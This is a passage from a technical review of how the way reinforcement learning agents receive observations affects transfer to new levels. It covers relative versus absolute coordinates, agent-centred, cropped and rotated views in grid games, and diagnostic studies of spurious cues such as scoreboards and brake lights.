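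The slow start shows that an encoding can transfer well without being compact. Twelve continuous light readings allow far more combinations than the coordinates of a single small world, so skills based on them take longer to learn at first and are worth learning only if the agent meets more worlds. In a second domain, the agent sorted objects on conveyor belts using a camera that could see at most 15 units along the current belt. Its camera-based skills overtook the problem-specific ones by the fifth training system, but the camera's limited range kept them from matching perfect skills.

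Later work kept this division between portable and local information. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris let an agent learn a vocabulary of symbols in its own frame of reference and reuse it in new tasks. The agent must still add task-specific information before the symbols are sufficient for planning.

Konidaris and Barto predicted in their 2006 report that agent-spaces would usually be centred on the agent, but probably on an object in manipulation tasks. Twenty years later, researchers began to test the choice of centre.

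### The same networks with absolute and relative coordinates

Most of these early comparisons changed the amount of information along with its form. A 2026 study by Derstroff and colleagues comes much closer to changing only the form. They do not claim relative coordinates are new, since work on teams of agents already used them.

Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Software read the type, position and velocity of each object directly from the game's memory and passed them to one of two kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron took all the objects as one long vector, with a fixed slot for each object. A transformer processed each object separately and then combined information between objects through attention, so it needed no fixed order. Each network was trained once with absolute coordinates and once with coordinates relative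 to the player's figure. A fifth agent, a convolutional network, learned from pixels. All five used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for 10 million steps, with five random seeds per game.

To combine games with different scoring systems, Derstroff and colleagues use the human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random player's score) / |human score − random player's score|,

which is 0 for random play and 1 for human level. They then average the middle half of the results, leaving out the top and bottom quarters, so that a few extreme scores do not dominate. To measure robustness, they test the trained agents without further training and compute the share of performance that remains,

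(score in the changed game − lowest possible score) / (score in the original game − lowest possible score).

| Network and input | Score in original games | Loss when the frame shifts | Loss when the list is shuffled | Loss in modified games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute | 0.54 | 50% | About 0% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative | 1.10 | About 1% | About 0% | 4% |
| Perceptron, absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
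| Perceptron, relative | 0.77 | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Convolutional network, pixels | 0.69 | 88% | Does not apply | 7% |

Relative coordinates doubled the transformer's score and raised the perceptron's by about a quarter. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains are 0.49 to 0.63 and 0.09 to 0.22, respectively, so neither gain is likely to be due to the choice of random seeds. With absolute coordinates, both networks scored below the network that took raw pixels as input, even though their inputs included the exact position of every object.

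These scores come from the games the agents trained on, so they say nothing yet about transfer.

The effect of the encoding also varied widely between games. In Asterix, where the player moves between rows and collects objects, relative coordinates raised the transformer's average from 10,848 to 213,542 but the perceptron's only from 1,226 to 1,265. In Breakout and Freeway, the transformer scored almost the same with both encodings. It did worse with relative coordinates in two games, Kangaroo and Pong. One exceptional seed explains the Kangaroo result. For Pong, where the average fell from 18 to 13, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the game is harder without absolute positions. But the perceptron scored 18 with either encoding, so this explains at most part of the drop.

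The transformer's gain was large partly because its baseline was poor. With absolute coordinates it scored −11 in Boxing and 217 in Ms. Pac-Man, while the perceptron, given the same coordinates, scored 93 and 2,399. The transformer barely learned these games until it was given relative coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues think the transformer gains more because it can use each object's relative position separately and then combine them. The architecture may also contribute in another way. A perceptron receives all the objects in one vector, so its first layer can subtract the player's position from the ball's. The transformer's first layer processes one object at a time, so with absolute coordinates the network has to compute every relation through attention. If so, a relative encoding helps more when the network would have more difficulty computing the relation itself.

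### Shifted frames and modified games

For the shifted-frame test, Derstroff and colleagues trimmed a random part of the empty border around the game, which moves the picture without cutting off any content. For agents with object lists, they added the same offset to every coordinate. The subtraction in the relative encoding removes this offset, so the test only checks the invariance theorem for relative policies. These policies' losses of 1% and 5% come only from variation between sets of test episodes.

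The other agents' losses are informative because no theorem determines them. A network given absolute coordinates could learn to ignore a common offset, but the frame never moved in the training games, so ignoring one brought no benefit in training. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the absolute transformer's score fell from 18 to −15 and the pixel network's from 17 to −19. The pixel network's 88% loss was the largest, so its convolutional layers did not by themselves make its actions independent of position.

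The modified games come from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. One variant hides the opponent in Pong, another stops the cars in Freeway, and others rearrange the ice floes in Frostbite or change the force on the ball in Breakout. These changes alter the relative positions or the rules, so relative policies receive inputs that differ from those in training, and the theorem does not predict how well they will perform. A loss of 4% instead of 30% is therefore an experimental result about zero-shot generalisation.

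In some tests, the absolute agents' scores fell sharply while the relative agents' scores did not. With the cars stopped in Freeway, the absolute transformer's score fell from 31 to 8 and the absolute perceptron's from 31 to 0, while both relative agents stayed at 32. With the opponent hidden in Pong, both absolute agents dropped from 18 to about −20, and neither relative agent's score fell. Perhaps a relative encoding makes the useful relation between ball and paddle so easy to read that agents are less likely to learn to rely on accidental ones, but Derstroff and colleagues did not test this.

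Relative coordinates gave no protection in one important variant, which the averages do not show. This variant switches Ms. Pac-Man to level 2, the closest the study comes to an unseen level. The relative transformer's score fell from 2,449 to 214, the relative perceptron's from 3,643 to 241, and the pixel network's from 3,907 to 466. Across all the modified games, the relative agents were about as robust as the pixel network, which lost 7%. The evidence supports using relative rather than absolute coordinates for policies that receive object lists, but it does not support choosing object lists over pixels.

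A bad policy can also retain a large share of its performance, for the same reason that it can have a small generalisation gap. The absolute transformer scored −11 in Boxing both before and after HackAtari swapped the starting positions.

Derstroff and colleagues tested a different symmetry by shuffling the list of objects without changing the scene. The perceptrons' performance collapsed with either encoding because they depend on each object being in its own slot, while the transformers were unaffected. An object's slot is an arbitrary name, much like the block names in Finney and colleagues' work, and changing the frame of reference doesn't remove a policy's dependence on names. Invariance to order has to come from the network or from sorting the list consistently.

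### The choice of anchor

The theorem holds whichever object serves as the anchor, so if invariance to shifts were all that mattered, any object would do. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in Tag, a simulated square arena ten units wide. The player chases a target that tries to get away, and catches it by coming within one unit of it. The arena also contains five distractors, which move like the target but have a different colour, and two fixed landmarks. After each catch, the target and distractors reappear at random places. Objects have headings, so the encoding includes the rotation as well as the subtraction.

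The agents trained for 3 million steps with five seeds. The table gives the average number of catches in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Transformer | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Policies given coordinates measured from a landmark score close to those given absolute coordinates. Landmark coordinates do not change if the whole arena moves, landmarks included, so the policy is guaranteed to act the same after such a move, but the arena never moves. Because the landmark is fixed, measuring from it changes every absolute coordinate in the same way, and scenes with different absolute coordinates still give the policy different inputs. For example, a target two units ahead of the player produces a different input in each part of the arena.

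Besides being invariant to frame shifts, the encoding therefore has to give the same input to situations that recur in the task and need the same action. Measuring from either the player or the target does this, since a chase depends on where the two are relative to each other. The perceptron's result with the target anchor is less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 14.7.

Anchoring the coordinates to a distractor is worse than using no anchor, because the distractor's random movement changes every other coordinate. The encoding still contains all the information about the chase, since the player and target are both in the list. A network could in principle work out their relation from those two entries, but neither network learned to do so in 3 million steps.

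Derstroff and colleagues also changed the number of objects after training. With the player as anchor, the transformer made 21.9 catches with no distractors and 22.5 with ten distractors, twice the number used in training. It also made 21.9 catches with both landmarks removed, although they were its only indication of its position in the arena. This is zero-shot generalisation, but it is partly due to the transformer, because the perceptron has no slots for extra objects.

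### Foosball and the limits of the evidence

In simulated table football, the agent controls eleven figures on four rods. Derstroff and colleagues chose the ball as the anchor because no single figure matters most. The agents learned by playing against themselves for about 6.6 billion steps. To compare two methods, the researchers played each of the five seeds of one against each of the five seeds of the other, for a total of 50,000 goals. The transformer with absolute coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals against the transformer with relative coordinates, and a perceptron that received the rods' joint positions and the ball's absolute position scored 330.

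The margin is very large, but it reflects the weakness of the absolute transformer as much as the strength of the relative one. The absolute transformer also lost heavily to the perceptron, scoring only 3,895 of 50,000 goals. Derstroff and colleagues did not train a perceptron with relative coordinates on this game, so the result does not show how much relative coordinates would help a network that handles absolute positions better.

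All of these results depend on a hand-picked anchor that is visible at every moment, which a real system may lack. The results from Tag show how much a wrong choice of anchor would hurt performance. Derstroff and colleagues leave automatic selection and the use of several anchors at once to future work. They also did not compare their encoding with a network that receives the displacement between every pair of objects. Such a network would have the same invariance without an anchor, but it would need many more inputs.

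They also assume perfect object detection. An error in locating the player corrupts only one entry in the list if coordinates are absolute, but it shifts every other entry if positions are measured relative to the player. In that case, an error in the player's heading also moves distant objects more than near ones. All the experiments used simulated two-dimensional scenes with exact positions, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain with a camera and an imperfect detector.

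## Experiments with cropped, centred and rotated views in grid games

A designer can change the frame of reference for a list of coordinates with one subtraction. When the observation is an image, the designer has to shift, rotate or crop the whole image, and the network still has to locate the objects in it. Grid games suit experiments with these transformations because their maps have square cells, so a program can shift the view by whole cells and rotate it by exact quarter turns.

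### Six views of four arcade games

In 2020, Ye and colleagues used four arcade games from GVGAI, a framework for testing game-playing programs. They transformed the agent's observations in three ways. Translation centres the picture on the agent. Rotation turns the picture so that the agent faces up, then rotates the chosen action back to the original orientation. Cropping keeps only a small window around the agent, five by five cells in their illustration.

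Cropping, centring and rotation can each be on or off, but cropping around the agent also centres it, so there are six possible views instead of eight. For each view of each game, three networks were trained with an advantage actor-critic method until performance levelled off, which took 200 to 400 million frames. Each network was then run 20 times on each training level and each test level.

In Zelda, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and navigating around walls. The game has five training levels and 45 test levels, all designed by people. Simple Zelda has no walls or enemies, and its key and door are on the agent's left in training and on its right in testing. Its 1,190 training levels and 1,190 test levels cover every possible arrangement on each side. In Boulderdash, the agent has to collect ten diamonds and then reach an exit while avoiding enemies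 and falling boulders. In Solarfox, a spaceship that never stops moving has to collect diamonds while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map. Boulderdash and Solarfox each have five hand-made training levels and 50 computer-generated test levels.

The table gives the average share of test levels won, with the share of training levels in brackets. All cropped views are also centred.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
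|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0% (100%) | 0.4% (76.7%) | 0.0% (19.0%) | 49.0% (87.7%) |
| Rotated | 70.5% (100%) | 1.1% (81.0%) | 0.1% (12.3%) | 1.5% (29.5%) |
| Centred | 3.8% (100%) | 1.0% (78.7%) | 0.2% (30.0%) | 86.1% (87.0%) |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% (100%) | 0.9% (75.0%) | 0.0% (28.3%) | 55.1% (74.0%) |
| Cropped | 14.9% (100%) | 5.2% (66.7%) | 0.8% (8.3%) | 90.7% (95.7%) |
| Cropped and rotated | 62.9% (99.9%) | 22.0% (65.7%) | 1.0% (10.7%) | 86.4% (85.5%) |

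Solarfox gives the clearest evidence that changing the view can improve transfer without making the training levels easier. Centring the picture raised the test result from 49.0% to 86.1%, while the training result stayed at about 87%. Ye and colleagues think this is because playing well depends on the ship's distance from diamonds, bullets and edges, and very little on its position on the map.

In the same game, networks given rotation without centring won only 29.5% of the training levels. They failed to learn the game, so their 1.5% win rate on test levels is weak evidence about transfer. Whenever the ship turned, the whole picture turned too, including the bullets and edges it had to avoid. Ye and colleagues suggest that this made relative positions harder to extract.

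The paper concludes that an agent with a narrow, forward-facing view can beat "up to 90%" of new levels after training on only five. That figure comes from Solarfox, with a view that was cropped but not rotated, and so not forward-facing. Agents with the unchanged view already won about half the test levels in that game. With all three transformations, agents won 86.4% of the Solarfox test levels, and the best result in Zelda was 22.0%.

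Boulderdash adds almost nothing to the comparison, because agents won at most 1% of test levels and 30% of training levels with any view. Ye and colleagues point out that the image did not show how many diamonds the agent had collected, and that on some levels it is impossible to collect every diamond.

### Why rotation passes the left-to-right test

In Simple Zelda, every network won almost all of its training levels, so the test results reflect only transfer. Without rotation, the networks won at most 14.9% of the test levels. Centring could not help much, because a key three cells to the agent's left and a key three cells to its right still produce different images.

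Rotating the view removes this difference. Suppose the key in a training level is three cells to the left of the agent and one cell up. If the agent starts facing right, the rotated view puts the key three cells behind it and one to its left. Turning the whole level by 180 degrees produces a test level with the key three cells to the right of the agent and one cell down. An agent that starts there facing left gets the same rotated view. Ye and colleagues chose the starting direction at random, so each opening view in a test level should match one in training.

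In preliminary experiments, policies trained with a cropped and rotated view still won almost no test levels. They had memorised going left, even though the view should have hidden which way left was. Ye and colleagues concluded that the agent's own figure revealed the direction. Rotating the view also rotates the figure, so a policy can tell which way is left from the figure's orientation and win every training level by going that way. The researchers compare this to earlier agents that relied on a game's scoreboard.

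They therefore replaced the figure with a square of one colour, which looks the same after any quarter turn. The square improved test performance in every experiment, and all the results in the table use it. A re-encoding can thus fail because of a few leftover pixels, even when its geometry is correct.

Keys and doors rotate with the picture too, so they could also show the network which way the view was rotated. But when Ye and colleagues replaced every object with a square, the results were about the same as when they replaced only the agent. Networks with rotated views won 49.0% to 70.5% of the test levels. They would have won nearly all of them if the test views matched the training views exactly, so some other difference between the two sets must remain. Ye and colleagues did not identify it.

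### Few levels with many walls

Zelda is a harder test because the agent has to learn from five levels and then navigate 45 new ones. It won 0.4% of the new levels with the unchanged view, about 1% with rotation but no cropping, 5.2% with cropping but no rotation, and 22.0% with both. The last figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across the three networks, which is much smaller than the gain over the unchanged view.

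A view of the whole map shows the network only five wall layouts, which it can memorise. The contents of a small window repeat much more often. A corridor that bends right, or an enemy two cells ahead, can occur in many places on the same map, and rotation makes a corridor that runs north look like one that runs east. This fits the expectation that a relative encoding helps most with close-range behaviour. However, the agent still lost most of the new levels.

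The best view depends on the game. Rotation was essential in Simple Zelda but reduced performance in Solarfox, and the reduction was small only if the view was also cropped. Still, cropping, centring and rotating the view in every game would have given the best result in Simple Zelda and Boulderdash, and a result within the spread between networks in the other two games.

Cropping may also help by making objects easier to recognise, apart from any effect of hiding the rest of the map. The network takes an 84-by-84 image whatever the view, so a cropped window presumably shows each cell at a larger size.

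### Separating the frame from the size of the view

Unlike the original view, a cropped view moves with the agent and hides most of the map. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues had already separated these two changes in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019). They tested generalisation to new instructions instead of new maps. An agent in a nine-by-nine room learned to go to each of ten objects when told to lift it, and to carry three of them to a bed. In the test, it had to carry the other seven to the bed.

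Hill and colleagues trained five networks in each of three conditions. The agent received a picture and a written instruction, and could move up, down, left or right. It combined a small convolutional network with a memory. In the first condition, the picture showed the whole room from above. In the second, it showed the five-by-five block of cells around the agent, and scrolled as the agent moved but did not rotate. In the third, the agent did a similar task in a simulated three-dimensional room, seen from its own viewpoint.

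| View | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed view of the grid | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Scrolling view of the grid | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Three-dimensional room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Scrolling made training harder but improved the test result, so easier learning cannot explain the gain. The statistical evidence is weak, though, because with five networks per condition and a standard deviation of 0.14 in both, the difference between 0.40 and 0.60 only just passes the usual 5% threshold.

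Hill and colleagues considered whether the hidden cells were responsible for the gain. An agent that cannot always see the bed has to remember where it was, and this might lead to a more robust policy. To test this, they trained agents with a scrolling window twice as large as the room, which kept the whole room in view. These agents scored 0.64, about the same as agents with the small window, and their scores varied much less between networks. The moving frame was therefore enough to produce the gain, even with no cells hidden.

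The larger window had a slightly lower resolution, seven pixels per cell instead of nine. Hill and colleagues also ran a fixed view at this resolution to check its effect, but do not report the score. The lower resolution seems unlikely to account for an improvement of 0.24.

Another possible explanation was that the agent lost track of itself in the fixed view. When it picked up an object, the object covered it in the picture, and it had to remember which object it was under. In the scrolling view, it was always in the middle. Hill and colleagues redrew the fixed view so that the agent stayed visible behind the object. Test accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.42 when the object hid the agent, so losing sight of itself was not the problem.

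They attribute the effect to the agent's constant place in the picture. With the fixed view, a carried object can appear in any of 81 cells, and the network has to learn what carrying looks like from only three objects. The scrolling view always shows the carried object in the same place. The similar score in the three-dimensional room fits this account but does not confirm it, because that room also differed in its perspective, its 26 actions and the variety of images it produced.

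### Windows, neighbours and distances

In 2023, Altmann and colleagues tested agent-centred views on grids where the policy reads the type of each cell directly instead of pixels. They compared the full grid with three reduced observations. Radius CROP is the five-by-five window around the agent. Action CROP contains only the four cells the agent could step into next. Object CROP lists the distance and direction to the nearest cells of each type, such as walls and goals, so it is close to the relative coordinates of the previous section.

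In the first test, the agent had to cross a seven-by-nine grid with holes. It earned 50 points for reaching the goal, lost one for each step, and lost 50 for falling into a hole, which ended the episode. The agents trained on a single layout and were then tested with the holes moved. Agents learned optimal policies for the training layout with all four observations, but those using the window or the distance list needed about half as many training steps as those using the full grid.

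On the new layout, policies that observed the full grid scored −50 at best, and a map of their preferred moves shows them walking straight into the nearest hole. All three reduced observations led to policies that took the shortest safe path. The policy with the window could do so from any cell, even though training had always started in the top left corner.

This test is easier than it looks because only the holes moved. An agent that sees only its four neighbours cannot see the goal from a distance, but it can probably learn to move in a default direction and step around holes. The result shows that a policy that sees the full grid can come to depend on the exact layout, which is unsurprising when it has trained on only one.

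The maze experiments are harder. In each, Altmann and colleagues trained eight networks per method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm.

- After training on 100 random mazes of seven by seven cells, policies with the full grid scored near the maximum on those mazes. On one held-out maze, they did well for the first 100,000 steps, but their return then fell almost to −100, which means that they never reached the goal. All three reduced observations led to returns of about 40.
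- After training on a single maze of eleven by eleven cells, no method did well across 100 new ones. Policies with the window or the four neighbours at least reached the goal in some of them, and the four-neighbour policies did best, despite a lower return in training.
- After training on 100 mazes of eleven by eleven cells, only policies with the window learned to solve most of the training mazes. They also scored about 20, which is near the optimum, on the held-out maze.

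The policy trained on the distance list overfitted in the single large maze, although the list is also centred on the agent. Centring does not prevent a policy from memorising a route if each observation occurs in only one place, and with one training maze, even a short list of distances may be almost unique to each position.

### Was random augmentation a fair competitor?

Altmann and colleagues also compared their reduced observations with random augmentation, using crops, shifts and blanked-out patches from Laskin and colleagues' method for images. In the small mazes, the augmented policies scored below −20 in training, while policies given the window or the full grid scored about 40. On a single large maze, the augmented policies scored close to −100. They had not learned the training task, so their results cannot show how well augmentation helps a competent policy to generalise.

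The settings probably contributed to this. Altmann and colleagues kept the proportions recommended for images, but a six-by-six crop of a seven-by-seven maze can take only four positions, which adds little variety. A blanked-out patch of two by two cells can hide the agent, the goal or the only way through, whereas a patch of similar proportions in a detailed image usually leaves part of each object visible. For fairness, they applied augmentation to the same grid of cells as the other methods, but this puts methods designed for pictures at a disadvantage.

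The test on the single small maze is also unreliable. Despite their poor training returns, the augmented policies scored about as well there as policies with reduced observations. Full-grid policies trained with an older actor-critic algorithm did too. If policies that can barely solve the training mazes do well on the test maze, success there is weak evidence of general skill. The comparison therefore supports using the window rather than the full grid, but it doesn't show whether re-encoding is better than augmentation.

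### Agents that build levels

The effect of window size is particularly clear in agents that design game levels instead of playing them. In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) trained an agent that goes through a map cell by cell and decides whether to change each one. In one task, it had to build a maze with the longest possible route from a player to a door, both placed at random and then fixed. The agent was trained on maps of 16 by 16 cells and tested on maps of up to 32 by 32.

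Every observation was a window centred on the cell the agent was editing, so the frame of reference stayed the same and only the amount of the map the agent could see changed. A 31 by 31 window shows the whole training map from any cell, since no other cell is more than 15 rows or columns away. The table gives the average reward. Larger maps allow longer routes, so rewards can only be compared within a column.

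| Window | 16 × 16 map (as in training) | 24 × 24 map | 32 × 32 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 59.1 |
| 16 × 16 | 48.2 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| 24 × 24 | 41.9 | 18.6 | 0.4 |
| 31 × 31 | 51.4 | −10.2 | −14.7 |

The ranking of window sizes almost completely reversed on maps larger than those used in training. The largest window, which was best on the training size, became the worst, and the smallest became the best. Earle and colleagues attribute this to the special cells that fill the part of a window beyond the edge of the map. With a large window, the agent can work out its exact position from these border cells and build one memorised level. On a larger map, the border is in a different place, so this strategy fails.

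This qualifies the result of Hill and colleagues, who found that a centred view of the whole room worked as well as a small window. Their room never changed size, so its walls remained a reliable guide to position. When the test changes the size of the map, centring is not enough, because a wide window still shows the map's edges, which reveal absolute position.

A smaller window also makes the network smaller, which might by itself reduce overfitting. To check this, Earle and colleagues enlarged the networks with small windows until all had about the same number of parameters, using a task with keys, doors and enemies as well as walls. On maps of 32 by 32 cells, networks with a three-by-three window had an average score of 583, compared with 491 for those with the full view. The three-by-three networks had scored 548 before they were enlarged, so the extra parameters, if anything, helped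 them. On rectangular maps of random size up to the same limit, the advantage of the small window was much smaller, at 142 against 134.

In a follow-up study, *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found similar results with teams of three agents editing the same map. They trained the teams with windows 3, 16 or 31 cells across. The teams scored 133, 104 and 117 respectively on maps of the training size, and 375, 290 and 260 on 32 by 32 maps. The smallest window was best in both cases.

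With a single agent, the smallest window was not always the best. When the agent had just enough steps to edit each cell once, the average rewards on the 32 by 32 maps were 102 for the smallest window, 125 for the middle one and 80 for the full view. With 50% more steps, the two smaller windows both averaged about 120, and the full view averaged 74. The full view consistently did worst on large maps, but the best window depended on the task.

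All these agents used reinforcement learning, so the view also affected the data they gathered. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2022), in *Path of Destruction*, avoided this problem during training by using supervised learning. They took 50 hand-made Zelda levels, changed them at random one cell at a time, and trained networks to undo each change. The networks could then turn a random grid into a new level. They saw a window around the changed cell that was 5, 9 or 15 cells across, and the largest window covered the whole map.

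The full view led to a playable level in 87% of attempts, compared with 54% for the middle window and 38% for the smallest. But many of the full-view levels were nearly the same as each other or as a training level. After Siper and colleagues removed any that differed from another in less than 10% of their cells, the order reversed, with 18% of attempts giving a playable and distinct level for the full view, 29% for the middle window and 38% for the smallest.

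### View size in MiniGrid in 2026

Newer evidence comes from MiniGrid, a collection of small navigation tasks in which the agent normally receives a seven-by-seven-cell view rotated to match its heading. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, compared this view with a five-by-five view and the whole map. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, for 10 million steps and tested it on random seeds not used in training.

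In a task with moving obstacles, the network succeeded in 91% of episodes with the seven-by-seven view, 87% with the five-by-five view, and only 5% with the whole map. The whole-map view also uses a different frame of reference, so the large gap could come from the frame, the amount of information or both. In a task that requires remembering an object, the network succeeded in 22% of episodes with the seven-by-seven view, 49% with the five-by-five view and 40% with the whole map. The averages for the two larger views varied by about 20 points across the three runs. In the other two tasks, the network almost always failed with every view.

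The same study shows that all three views provide enough information for a nearly perfect policy, so the differences in the Q-network's results reflect what it managed to learn. A coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra read each task's source code and wrote a policy as an ordinary program, which could record what it had seen. With one revision for each new view, the programs succeeded in at least 98% of episodes in all four tasks. Without the revision, programs written for the seven-by-seven view mostly failed with the others because they expected a different input format.

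The size of a small agent-centred view seems to matter less. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained policies without memory on nine-by-nine maps that changed every episode, then tested them on 100 held-out maps, with ten runs per condition. Policies that had to find a gap in a wall succeeded in 100% of episodes with a seven-by-seven view and 96% with a five-by-five view. When lava replaced the wall, the rates were 76% and 71%.

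They mainly studied reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for progress towards the goal. They preregistered their hypotheses and detected no effect of view size on the benefit of shaping. However, when the extra reward followed the shortest path around the wall, three of ten runs with the smaller view never learned the task, while all ten runs with the larger view did. Shrinking the view can make learning less reliable when combined with other choices, even if it does little harm by itself.

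An observation can combine several frames of reference. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for a similar task, finding and picking up a blue pyramid on a nine-by-nine grid. It includes the agent's absolute position, the pyramid's absolute position, the offset between them and three seven-by-seven maps of the agent's surroundings. Policies that used this observation succeeded 99% of the time. The result shows that redundant frames need not prevent learning, but it does not show which frames the policies used or how well they would perform on a larger grid.

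### Small networks, few seeds and known positions

Most of these studies used small networks, and Ye and colleagues suggest that a larger one might generalise better. They leave open whether their networks were unable to learn to centre and turn the view themselves, or just did not learn it from so few levels. Earle and colleagues' experiments with enlarged networks show that having fewer parameters does not explain the advantage of small windows, but they do not show what a much larger network could learn from a full view.

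More varied training could also reduce the need for a special view. Earle and colleagues tested this by training some of their maze builders on rectangular maps of random size, up to 16 by 16 cells. On new maps in the same size range, the full view earned an average reward of 18.7, almost as much as the eight-by-eight window's 20.1. On new maps of up to 32 by 32 cells, the full view scored −0.7 and the small window 25.1. Varied training therefore helped the full view keep up only within the range of sizes that training covered. Siper and colleagues also varied the number of training levels, but only with the smallest window, so they did not test whether more levels would help the full view catch up.

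The small number of training runs limits the precision of the results. Ye and colleagues trained three networks per condition, as did Zhang and colleagues, while Hill and colleagues trained five. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten, and in the lava task without extra reward, one of the ten never learned with the larger view and two never learned with the smaller. If a method fails in two runs out of ten, all three runs in a smaller study will succeed about half the time, hiding the problem. Chance failures are unlikely to explain the largest differences, such as 0% against 70.5% in Simple Zelda, but they could change the ranking of views with similar results.

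All the centred views also depend on the agent's exact position. Ye and colleagues took it from the game engine, and Altmann and colleagues' method requires it as an input. Ye and colleagues suggest that an image tracker could find the agent instead, and that the agent's recent moves could reveal its heading, but they tested neither idea. As with relative coordinates, an error in locating the agent would shift everything else in the input.

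## Diagnostic studies of what policies read from their observations

Comparing test scores can show that one encoding transfers better than another, but not which parts of the observation a policy uses. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, rotated views failed until a plain square replaced the agent's figure. They discovered only through this failure and its fix that their policies were reading direction from the figure. Diagnostic studies look for such cues deliberately. The experimenter trains a policy, changes one part of what it observes, and checks whether it responds correctly. A change irrelevant to the task, such as a new colour for a car, should not affect the policy's behaviour, but the policy should follow the goal if the experimenter moves it.

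Diagnostic studies require an environment in which the experimenter can change one thing at a time. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks whose levels come entirely from a random generator limit the precision of experiments, and recommend adding factors that the experimenter controls.

Importance maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, show where a policy gets its information but not what it uses the information for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pong. The policy uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball, but the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the policy follows the game as a person would.

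### Parts of the image that only track progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies for Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the agent earns reward by moving right. They trained the policies on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Importance maps highlighted the timer and the background clouds. Both change as the agent advances, so on a familiar level a policy can use them to choose its next action.

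Song and colleagues then trained a policy that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. This shows that the scoreboard is enough to succeed on the training levels, but not that a policy with the full image relies on it. They therefore trained policies on the full image with a black rectangle covering the scoreboard. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. Because this experiment changed the encoding and retrained the policy, it is direct evidence that the encoding affected transfer. The gain was only about 10%, though, so the scoreboard was probably a minor cause of the poor results on new levels.

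To study the problem in isolation, Song and colleagues write the observation of state s in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f produces the parts of the observation that mean the same in every level, such as the agent and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the parts that depend on the level, such as the background, and h combines the two. The dynamics and rewards are identical in all levels, so any drop in performance on a new level must come from g_θ.

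A small linear example shows how the drop arises. Suppose the state is a single number s and the best action is also s. Level A displays the pair (s, s) and level B displays (s, −s). A linear policy outputs a weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights w₁ and w₂. In level A this sum is (w₁ + w₂)s, so any weights that add up to 1 give the best action. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, training on level A changes them equally and stops at ½ each. In level B, the policy then outputs ½s − ½s = 0 for every state. Training on both levels would leave only one solution, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Deleting the second number from the observation would have the same effect.

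Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step linear control problem, gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the policy's weight on the level-specific part of the observation, so a generalisation gap is unavoidable. In simulations of a longer problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. These irrelevant inputs therefore harmed generalisation even though the rest of the observation contained the whole state.

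An encoding can make a misleading cue available, but whether a policy learns to use it depends partly on the network. Song and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on images that contained only the level-specific part of the observation, so a policy could succeed only by memorising levels. In a linear control task, the smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, the middle one could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise even 2. On CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, the largest of these networks generalises best and the smallest worst.

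### Extra inputs in imitation learning

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain a similar problem with an imaginary car. One policy learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first policy learns to brake when the light is on, while the second has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

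The mistake is hard to notice because the policy can still match the expert on almost every recorded frame. Suppose an expert drives for 1,000 frames and brakes ten times, for 20 frames each time, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. But when the policy drives by this rule, the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on, so the policy never brakes.

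In the demonstrations, the light carries information about pedestrians because the expert brakes for them, but once the policy is driving, the light reflects only the policy's own earlier actions. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the problem because the expert produced those too.

De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies with the same network and demonstrations on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One policy in each pair also received its previous action, which was added to the state in the control tasks and drawn on the screen as a digit in the games. In the control tasks, the other policy received random noise instead, so that both inputs were the same size. The policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted the expert's held-out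 actions better but scored lower when it played.

They also cite results by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. Policies that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than policies that did not, but they averaged more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4). The spread around both averages was wide.

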